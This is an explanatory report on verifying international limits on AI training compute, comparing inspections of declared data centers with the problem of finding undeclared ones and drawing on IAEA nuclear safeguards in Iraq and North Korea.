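# Declared and undeclared compute: why inspecting known facilities can miss covert AI training

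## Compute monitoring and what a declaration covers

Compute monitoring is a proposed way to enforce rules on AI development by tracking the hardware. "Compute" means the computing work that trains or runs AI models, or the hardware that does the work. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters until it does well on its training data. Inference is the later use of the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Governments that wanted to hold back the most powerful models could agree to cap the compute used to train any one of them, and then check that nobody exceeds the cap. In most plans, checking starts with declarations, in which each party lists its data centers, the buildings where large numbers of chips work together. Inspectors then visit the listed sites.

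A party can cheat by running forbidden work at a declared site, one it has reported to the inspecting body, and hoping that the inspectors miss it. It can also run the work at an undeclared site, a data center that it should have reported but did not. Most of the engineering so far deals with cheating at declared sites.

### Why large training runs look monitorable

Software is hard to police because anyone can copy it, but training a leading model takes much more than software. Shavit (2023), an early source of the idea of compute monitoring, pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the largest training runs needed hundreds or thousands of specialized chips, linked by fast connections and running for weeks or months. Only sizable organizations can manage that, and they leave a physical trail of buildings, power supply, and deliveries of expensive equipment.

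The chips also come from very few companies, so anyone who wants to count them knows where to start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines this manufacturing requires.

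All this depends on how people build AI today. Shavit conceded that the scheme would lose its value if large training runs stopped mattering, or if ordinary consumer hardware were enough to do the training. Shavit also conceded that owners already held hundreds of thousands of older chips that governments might never locate. Scher and colleagues worry more about better algorithms, and cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. The smallest cluster worth watching shrinks just as fast. They doubt that any tolerable monitoring system would work for more than a few years at that rate, so their proposal also bans much AI research.

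### Operations, chips and thresholds

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second, so slow hardware can finish a big run if it has enough time. To compare different chips, writers convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is hardware as fast as one Nvidia H100, which Scher and colleagues put at 990 trillion FLOP per second for numbers stored in 16 bits.

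A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement's rules apply. It is a proxy for what a model can do, which governments would prefer to regulate directly. Agreements use compute because an operator can calculate the FLOP before training, when nobody can yet reliably predict the model's abilities.

### A declaration regime, step by step

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted an agreement that is a convenient example because it sets out the procedure article by article, with numbers. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The drafters admit that no political will for this exists, and they call their numbers guesses. A milder agreement would still need most of the same procedures.

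The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for near-frontier models in August 2025 (the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24). It also bans further training of existing models beyond 10^23 FLOP, since many strong models are already public and nobody can recall them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are free of oversight. For runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits, the developer must report the run before starting it, hand over the code, give supervised access to the training data, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing. The drafters' commentary describes these runs as needing a report but no approval, although the text of the article clearly requires approval.

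Those rules cover training runs, while the register covers hardware, including clusters much smaller than the term "data center" suggests. Parties must declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would therefore have to be declared.

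The limit of 16 H100s comes from the training thresholds. At half their peak speed, and using 8-bit numbers to double the pace, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. An owner just under the limit could therefore exceed the lower threshold unnoticed in about a week, but reaching the higher one, above which training is prohibited, would be impractical.

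Once the agreement enters into force, each government has 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit its register to a new technical body. Large data centers can stay where they are and remain privately owned. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to one another. Governments must update it at least every 90 days, and they must give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory to the declared site that receives them.

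At a listed site, inspectors check the inventory against the register and check what the chips are doing. The draft lists several methods for the second check: inspectors on the premises, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, monitoring functions inside the chips, and re-running declared work to see whether the results match. Military and intelligence sites may get less intrusive treatment. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors verify that they stay off.

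If a count comes up a hundred chips short, for example, any party can query the government concerned, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the query and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the case goes to an Executive Council, which can call for documents and technical meetings or approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on the facility.

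The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and takes its proactive decisions by consensus. If that rule covers findings of violation, a finding against either country seems unlikely. The draft also lets a single state take protective actions on credible evidence, as a last resort, with the Council reviewing them afterwards. This avoids the need for prior consensus, but it is an alarming alternative.

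### How many chips inspectors would need to see

Continuous monitoring of every site is expensive, so Shavit proposed sampling chips instead. Each chip would save a fingerprint of its memory at random moments, and the owner would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random from the owner's list, check them for tampering, and ask the owner to show which recorded run produced each fingerprint. Inspecting a single chip that took part in a forbidden run would be enough to expose the run.

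The number of inspections follows from simple probability. Let q be the chance that one randomly chosen chip carries evidence. It is the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved a fingerprint during the monitoring period. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need about

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

inspections over the life of the run. Take an owner of 100,000 H100s who uses 314 of them for a year, which gives a run of about 10^25 FLOP. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of the participating chips will have one after a month, so q is about 0.3%. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of success must then examine some 770 chips over the year. A run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, would need only ten chips, and catching it would take more than 24,000 inspections. Big runs are the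 easy ones. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could police runs of 10^25 FLOP across a world stock of ten million chips, somewhat fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had in 2021.

The calculation assumes the owner's list is complete. If the 314 chips are in a building that the owner never reported, q is zero, and no number of inspections will find the run. Shavit's scheme therefore also requires tracking chips from the factory onward, in addition to the chip's own records and the owner's records of training.

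### The law in December 2026

There is no international inspection regime for compute. The rules now in force in the European Union and the United States apply to models and the companies that develop them, and they rely largely on what those companies report.

The EU's rules are stronger. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the Commission has been able to enforce such duties since August 2, 2026. The EU AI Act's *Article 91* lets it request documents and information from a model's provider, and *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model. It can also order corrective measures and, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web (2026) reported that refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine,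 and that the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request a model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level of access the provider's own staff have. But the request always goes to a known provider about a known model. These provisions don't empower the Commission to search premises or look for unreported compute. They would hardly cover a government that trained a model in secret and never offered it in Europe. Staffing is a further limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the enforcing office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

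The American framework is less demanding. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of June 2, 2026, directed agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Models qualify based on a classified test of their hacking ability, not a compute threshold. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and has no provisions for reporting compute, inspecting data centers, or finding unreported ones.

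### Checking the work at a known site

Tools for inspecting a declared site have improved quickly in 2026, mostly in the laboratory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. When they disguised training as inference, their detector caught the hardest disguise only 48–88% of the time, but adding a rule that looks for one telltale phase of training raised this to at least 98%. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that learns only the declared work and flags everything else. In a day's test, again on one chip, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. But an operator who secretly ran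 training while inspectors recorded the declared work as a reference could prevent the detector from catching it, without setting off an alarm. The evidence for whole buildings comes from simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a power meter outside the operator's control would detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they tried went undetected for a whole day in up to 13% of runs, and in small-scale tests it raised the compute needed for training to between roughly two and nearly four times the usual amount.

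*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap, not yet built, that would sit on every data cable leaving a data center and record a fingerprint of all traffic. Auditors could later demand the original traffic and check it against the declared work. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping these outside links would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center; links inside the building are harder to tap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may come to look more alike, so it is uncertain how long the power-based methods will keep working. Cankaya and colleagues place preventing undeclared compute "fully outside of the scope" of their design. The same limit applies to the probes and meters,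 because inspectors have to know which building to install them in.

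## Why inspecting declared sites cannot show that a declaration is complete

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing that should be in it is missing. If a government's register lists 8,000 chips at a data center and inspectors count 7,900, the declaration is incorrect. If the government also has a second data center that is not in the register, the declaration is incomplete, and it would be incomplete even if every line in it were accurate.

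When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports on a country, it considers separately whether the declared nuclear material is in peaceful use and whether there is any undeclared material. In 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the states it inspected had accepted its broadest inspection rights. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material.

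Some countries declare almost nothing. In an article for the IAEA (2003), Richard Hooper, a former director in its safeguards department, wrote that about 120 states had, or would soon have, a protocol suspending most inspection rules because they held so little nuclear material. For these states, Hooper noted, correctness and completeness are the same thing. The same would be true of a country that declared no data centers. Inspectors would have no declared sites to visit, and could only verify the claim that the country had none.

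### The argument and an example

The case against relying on site visits has three steps:

1. Inspectors choose which sites to visit from a list that the inspected party wrote.
2. The party knows where any violation is, and it decides what goes on the list.
3. A violation at an unlisted site therefore has no chance of a visit, however many visits the inspectors make.

Suppose a country lists 100 data centers, one of which is running forbidden training. Inspectors visit ten sites a year, chosen at random, and a visit always exposes a violation. The site running the training has a 10% chance of a visit in any one year. Its chance of going unvisited for five years is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of detection over that period is 41%. With 20 visits a year the chance rises to 67%, and with 100 detection is certain. If a visit exposes the violation only half the time, the five-year chance of detection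 with ten visits a year drops to 23%, though more money for inspections could fix that.

If the country does the forbidden training at a 101st data center that it never listed, the chance of a visit is zero, whether inspectors make ten visits a year or go to all 100 listed sites.

Inspectors who visit only declared sites will miss violations at an undeclared data center, whether the government hid it or simply forgot to list it. Deliberate omission also makes the declared sites a biased sample. If violations were scattered at random across all sites, a hundred clean sites would be decent evidence about the hundred and first. They are much weaker evidence when the violator decides which sites inspectors can see.

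The same limit applies to sampling data instead of buildings. Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps that would fingerprint all traffic leaving a data center, and they give a similar formula for checking the operator's records. If an operator misreports one record in a thousand, inspectors who check 3,200 records at random have a 96% chance of catching at least one false one, no matter how much traffic there is. But these checks cover only data centers that have a tap.

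Nuclear inspections have had the same problem. Hooper recalled that the IAEA used to verify that a state's initial report was correct and then check each listed location in turn, on the "tacit assumption" that the report was complete. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, most notably in Iraq.

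### Four claims that inspectors have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the IAEA's distinction into four subgoals for AI. It covers only large-scale computing, roughly what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months.

- **1A:** Declared work is what the operator says it is. If the operator reports training a certain model on certain data, that is what the chips did.
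- **1B:** Declared work follows the rules. An operator might honestly report a run that lacked a required approval, and hope that nobody notices.
- **2A:** Known clusters are not doing large amounts of undeclared work.
- **2B:** There are no undeclared clusters big enough to matter, whether inside a known data center or somewhere else entirely.

If all four claims are true, nobody has used large-scale compute to break the rules. Inspectors will never be certain of any of the claims, so in practice they can only estimate the probability that nobody has. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) makes a similar division. For most countries, the agency aims to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities "in the State as a whole". The last two correspond closely to 2A and 2B.

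The division is useful because a violator only has to get past one of the four. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation of 1A, 1B or 2A, but a 10% chance of catching a violation of 2B. A party that knows this will build a hidden cluster, and the system as a whole has about a 10% chance of catching it. Raising the 95% chances to 99% would not change that. Baker and colleagues note that the route that is hardest to detect may be so expensive that a violator prefers a riskier one. A violator might also split the forbidden work between known and hidden clusters so that each part is too small to notice. To guard against this, they propose a safety margin. If 2,000 chips' worth of forbidden work is the amount that matters, each check should be able to catch 1,000.

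Not every agreement needs all four. To verify a rule that obliges a company to do something, such as serving customers with the model it advertises, inspectors need only 1A, because a secret data center elsewhere wouldn't change which model customers receive. A cap on how much compute a party may own needs only ownership declarations and 2B, because it applies regardless of what the chips are doing. Verifying a limit on training requires showing that prohibited training did not happen anywhere, so it also needs 2B. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly treats finding the compute as a separate step, and discusses how to check compute use only where inspectors have already located the compute.

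### Kinds of undeclared compute

"Undeclared compute" suggests a secret building, but it covers several different things, and a check that works for one can be useless for another.

| What inspectors don't know about | Would visits to listed sites find it? | Other useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| A whole data center | Only indirectly, through records and staff | Tracking chips from the factory, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, satellite images |
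| Extra chips in a listed data center | Yes, if inspectors can go everywhere | Building plans, cameras, whistleblowers |
| Unreported work on listed chips | Yes, with the right instruments | Whistleblowers, interviews |
| Linked clusters, each too small to register | No | Tracking chips, stricter registration limits, whistleblowers |
| Hardware outside the rules' definition or territory | No | Broader definitions, export controls, intelligence |

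Baker and colleagues describe several ways to find an entire hidden data center, including whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. Inspectors could also check the location and owner of a random sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction, so that large numbers could not go missing unnoticed. Another option is chips that will not run without proof of compliance, which would make a hidden data center useless. But no such mechanism is ready, and inspectors would still have to find older chips by other means. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images and inspections of suspected sites lower, as supplements, because a determined government could defeat them.

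Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, although it would be much easier, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips. A stock of old chips large enough for a forbidden training run remains large enough even if it soon becomes a negligible share of the world's total. They don't trust voluntary registration of old chips either, because some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding some back.

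A listed data center can also contain undeclared chips. The sampling argument doesn't apply here, because inspectors will eventually visit every listed building, but they may not be allowed to see all of it. An inventory check compares the register with the chips in the rooms that inspectors enter, so it can find no discrepancy while other chips run in another room. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of verifying a facility's design, which includes visits during construction to make sure that there are no hidden rooms. The broader nuclear agreements also give inspectors short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site. Network taps depend on this kind of physical access too. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody is monitoring the premises to ensure that all traffic passes through the tap.

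The power probes, meters and taps in recent research are meant to detect unreported work on listed chips. Inspectors estimate how much computing the declared work should have taken and compare it with how much the chips did. If the declared jobs ran suspiciously slowly, or the chips drew more power than those jobs needed, something else may have been running. Baker and colleagues warn that such estimates are imprecise. With an error of 5%, a company with 100,000 chips could hide 5,000 chips' worth of work. This may be tolerable in the early years of an agreement, but it becomes less so as better algorithms reduce the amount of compute that matters.

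Hardware that the rules don't require a state to report is not, strictly speaking, undeclared. The IAEA's glossary defines an undeclared facility as one that a state was obliged to report and didn't. A declaration is complete if it covers everything the rules require, so under narrow rules a government can own a lot of compute that appears in no register and still have a complete declaration.

Scher and colleagues try to avoid this with a very broad definition. They see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft agreement covers any cluster that its owner could configure for AI and that exceeds the registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents. As a result, the rules begin to cover consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues put the computing power of 100 high-end gaming cards at 33 H100s, so about 50 of them in one building would have to be registered. Few individuals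 own that many, but some small businesses might.

Inspections can't cover chips in countries that haven't joined an agreement, because those countries have no obligation to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that such a state could misuse its own chips or rent them to a party to the agreement. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, states that don't join may not have such hardware at all, and members enforce this by controlling exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

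### Clusters below the registration size

The draft agreement forbids linking small clusters over a network to get around its limits, but nobody routinely inspects clusters too small to require registration, so a party could in principle break this rule unnoticed. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft originated, explains a change meant to address this problem.

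The original limit of 16 H100-equivalents applied only to speed. Under the revised definition, a cluster must also register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because the chips must store the model and a good deal of intermediate data during training. A cluster slow enough to stay under the speed limit can still have enough memory to be useful in a larger network, and the memory limit requires it to register.

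MIRI's researcher estimated the effect by reviewing published experiments on training across separate locations and building a simulator that extrapolates from them to untested scales. In the simulation, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and requires the violator to use five times as many clusters.

MIRI's claim that this "closes" the loophole seems too strong. A government that wants a forbidden model badly enough might well pay double. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold every year, that decline would offset the doubled cost in less than eight months, unless the draft's ban on AI research slows the trend.

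The fivefold increase in the number of clusters probably matters more. MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of locations, with technicians visiting each one to set it up and maintain it. Any technician could report the operation, and inspecting one location might turn up evidence that leads to the rest. The violator would also need thousands of chips that escaped the search for existing hardware at the start of the agreement. If that search misses many chips, the new definition won't make up for it.

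### Runs split across cloud accounts

Many developers rent their chips, and a renter can try to stay under a compute threshold by dividing one large job among several accounts or cloud companies. This is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transfers to avoid reporting requirements. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could detect it with data they mostly collect already.

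Seferis and Fist's method has two stages. In the first, the cloud company measures each job's total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. If all three are high, the job counts as training. If only one or two are high, it counts as potential training. They suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations where the law sets a threshold of 10^26, so that the pieces of a divided run are still flagged.

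In the second stage, the company adds up the computation used by each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, since each may have continued the one before. It also combines jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed exceeds a separate limit, the customer is inspected. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that anyone who stayed below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. Developers normally take about 100 days, and a model that took three years would be out of date when it was finished.

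Splitting a training run across sites doesn't change the total amount of computation. Disguising the run can only add activity, because the operations that training needs still have to happen. The sites also have to keep exchanging updates. Researchers have cut this traffic by a factor of about 500, but only with four groups of eight chips and models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist think the traffic of a frontier run would stand out even after a thousandfold cut.

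The method would fail if the parts of a model could train with hardly any communication, because little would connect the jobs. Some researchers have trained components separately and merged them at the end, though not at frontier scale.

This argument is decent, but Seferis and Fist didn't test the method on real jobs, and they say that public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. They also assume that fewer than ten companies can host such training, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they share records with each other or with a regulator. Such sharing barely exists today, and extending it across American, Chinese and European jurisdictions would require a separate international agreement.

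False alarms could be a bigger nuisance than they expect. They prefer needless inspections to missed violations because they assume very few customers can afford frontier training. But a thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform 10^24 operations in about a month, so customers who rent that much compute for ordinary purposes would keep appearing on the list of potential trainers.

Within these limits, the method can connect activities that look innocent individually, which site visits can't do. But it only works on customers of participating cloud companies, so it would miss a government using its own unlisted data center.

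### What declared sites can reveal about undeclared ones

In practice, a visit to one site often provides information about others, although the sampling argument assumes that it doesn't. A hidden data center needs chips, equipment, money and skilled people, and some of these are likely to come from organizations that inspectors already visit.

Hooper explained that the IAEA judges whether a declaration is complete by looking at the state as a whole and asking whether everything the agency knows fits together. It checks whether production and imports match the amount of material the declared program would use, whether the imported equipment is the right kind for that program, and whether facilities reported as closed are really closed. Inspectors also take samples at declared sites to look for traces of undeclared materials or activities. The agency compares all this with trade journals,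 news reports, satellite images and information from other governments, and asks the state to explain whatever doesn't fit.

If an AI company's invoices show that it bought 10,000 chips and its listed sites contain 8,000, inspectors have a reason to ask about the other 2,000, even if every listed site is in order. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing AI companies' finances and asking suppliers of data center equipment where their products went. They would also check whether a company's account of its activities is plausible. For example, a major AI developer that claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations would need to justify that claim.

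Staff at declared sites may also provide evidence of a secret project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google DeepMind's Gemini. A government that wanted to train a comparable model in secret would probably need some of the same specialists, and their colleagues at declared sites might notice that they had left. Interviews and whistleblower programs could reveal this. But Baker and colleagues expected automation to reduce the number of people involved, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so this evidence is likely to get weaker.

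In the earlier example, if each visit to a listed site had even a 1% chance of turning up something that points to the hidden one, fifty visits over five years would have a 39% chance of producing a lead. That is about as good as the 41% chance of visiting a violation at a listed site. The 39% figure is generous because it assumes the visits are independent. If the government has made sure that the same kind of record is clean everywhere, inspectors will find no more on the fiftieth visit than on the first. They would do better to vary what they check than to repeat the same check at more sites.

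Hooper thought that the completeness problem could not be solved unless the state cooperated closely, sometimes beyond its legal obligations, since inspectors may need to talk to particular people or see places that the agreement doesn't mention. North Korea cooperated at first, then much less once problems appeared, and in 2003 the IAEA still could not say whether the country's first report had been complete. The governments most likely to have something to hide are the least likely to help in this way. Inspectors can learn something from a refusal, but it doesn't tell them where to look.

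### Why checking the declared sites is still worthwhile

If nobody inspected the declared sites, a government would have no reason to build a secret one. It could divert a few thousand chips from an existing data center for a few months, using the power, cooling and staff already there. Good inspections prevent this, so a violator has to find unregistered chips and a place to run them, and hide the project from people who would ordinarily know about it. Baker and colleagues expect hiding a data center to cost more and involve more accomplices than building one openly, and each accomplice is a potential whistleblower.

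Inspections of declared sites can therefore deter violations they could never detect. How much they deter depends on how much it costs to cheat at an undeclared site and how likely that site is to be discovered. If a secret data center costs only slightly more and is almost impossible to find, strict inspections of declared sites will mostly move the cheating to undeclared ones.

Nuclear inspectors have found that they can inspect declared sites with less effort once they are confident that there are no undeclared ones. Spent reactor fuel can't be used in a bomb until someone extracts the plutonium, so once the IAEA is satisfied that a country has no secret plant for doing this, it can extend its target time for detecting a theft of fuel from three months to a year. Hooper noted that this doesn't apply to material that is already usable in weapons. AI inspectors probably couldn't relax their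 checks as much, because a chip taken from a declared data center can be used without further processing.

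## What nuclear inspectors learned about undeclared facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency has been checking countries' nuclear declarations for more than half a century, and its record is the best available test of how much inspectors can learn about undeclared sites from declared ones. Two cases from the early 1990s had different outcomes. In Iraq, inspectors visited a research center twice a year and missed a large weapons program, part of it at the same center. In North Korea, they took samples at a declared site and had evidence of undeclared plutonium within about two months.

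### What inspectors checked under the standard agreement

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% in natural uranium to around 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check that they comply.

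The template for these checks is IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. A state that signs an agreement on this model accepts inspection of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so leaving some out is a breach. In practice, though, inspectors measured the material the state reported, compared it with the operator's books, and relied on seals and cameras between visits. They aimed to detect "diversion of significant quantities" (INFCIRC/153, quoted in Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). A significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

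Accounting checks can expose a theft from a declared store, but not a secret plant. Accounting is still the primary basis for the IAEA's conclusions about declared material (IAEA 2013), and it works well for that purpose.

Governments had reasons to keep inspections narrow. Baker found that nuclear negotiators were under pressure to protect commercial secrets, limit costs and disruption, preserve their industries' competitiveness and respect national sovereignty. Negotiators of a compute agreement would face all of these pressures.

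### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared several facilities at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), written by one of the chief inspectors, explains that the agency's knowledge of the country came from twice-yearly visits to two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, according to *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq had put up many buildings for research on two methods of enriching uranium.

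Iraq's declared nuclear material did not reveal its secret weapons program, because the program had its own supply. Iraq later admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of making phosphate fertilizer. When inspectors returned in May 1991, after the Gulf War, they quickly located most of the declared fuel, even though Iraq had moved some of it during the bombing and buried it in farmland. The accounts of declared material were therefore in reasonable order.

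The UN Security Council had by then ordered Iraq to declare everything related to nuclear weapons, and had given the IAEA far wider powers than any ordinary agreement. Iraq's first declaration denied having any material usable in weapons. Following hints from governments, the first inspection team looked for a program based on centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. They found bombed buildings stripped of equipment. In one area, someone seemed to have done further damage after the bombing and scattered debris to cover the traces.

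At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, the team noticed that the site had required a huge supply of electricity and had many identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted that purpose. Soon after the team left Iraq, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets, outside Tuwaitha. Information also surfaced about an enrichment program that used powerful electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier. Experts who had worked on this method in the American bomb program of the 1940s studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya, which made the evidence much easier to interpret.

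A second team followed the discs to a military camp, where guards refused to let them in. When they got in three days later, the equipment was gone. They traced it to another camp and arrived without notice. While the guards argued, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On July 7, Iraq declared three enrichment methods, and inspectors later found a second site meant to duplicate Tarmiya. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, Iraq had expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. The IAEA later found no indication that Iraq had succeeded in making a weapon, according to conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

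Iraq is the standard example of why inspecting declared sites isn't enough, and a good one, although the inspections there were also weak. Inspectors free to enter every building at Tuwaitha might well have found the enrichment research, but they would still have had no reason to visit Tarmiya, which was supposed to be a transformer factory. They needed Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, foreign intelligence and a Security Council mandate to get there.

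### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it reported its nuclear material, and inspectors began checking whether the report was correct and complete. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes what followed.

North Korea showed inspectors some plutonium and liquid waste at a nearly completed reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear center. It said both came from a single campaign in 1990, when it processed fuel from a small reactor. Inspectors took samples. The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Reprocessing removes americium, which then builds up again as one of the plutonium isotopes decays, so the amount present shows roughly when the plutonium was last separated. Waste from the same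 campaign should match the plutonium.

By July the results contradicted the declaration. The plutonium matched neither the stated history of the fuel nor the waste, and neither the plutonium nor the waste was consistent with a single reprocessing campaign. In another statement, the IAEA said the waste indicated some undeclared plutonium, but the agency couldn't tell whether there were grams of it, which might come from a laboratory experiment, or kilograms, 8 of which are enough for a bomb.

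The agency asked for operating records and for access to two places at Yongbyon that it believed held nuclear waste. In September, its officials saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused a return visit and any sampling, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on third-party information. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it couldn't ignore what it knew about the two sites.

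In February 1993, the agency formally demanded access through a special inspection, a rarely used procedure that can cover places routine visits don't. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On April 1, the agency's board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council. According to a UN account, the Council voted on the matter in May, with 13 in favor and China and Pakistan abstaining.

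Inspections of a declared site can expose undeclared activity. In North Korea they did so within weeks, even though the government was trying to prevent it. The method worked because the undeclared plutonium had apparently passed through the declared plant, or at least left waste there. Iraq's secret program had its own uranium and factories, so similar samples from the country's declared fuel would probably have shown nothing. Inspectors could detect a hidden data center this way only if it left some trace at a declared one.

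The samples also gave the agency a reason to demand access. Foreign intelligence pointed to the two buildings, but alone it would have been easier to dismiss as a hostile government's allegation. Even with both kinds of evidence, inspectors did not get into the buildings.

### The reforms of the 1990s

Baker concludes that Iraq's near success drove governments to greatly strengthen the system. In 1993, the IAEA began a review, named Programme 93+2 because it was meant to take two years. The review separated measures the agency could adopt under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites, from those that needed new legal rights. The second group became the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state decides whether to accept. The agency's board approved its model text, INFCIRC/540, in 1997.

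Under INFCIRC/153, states declare nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Under the Additional Protocol, they also declare much of what a secret program would need before it had any material to report: uranium mines, research on enrichment and reprocessing, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialized equipment. They also describe every building on a nuclear site and give their nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can check these declarations through short-notice visits beyond the routine ones, known as complementary access.

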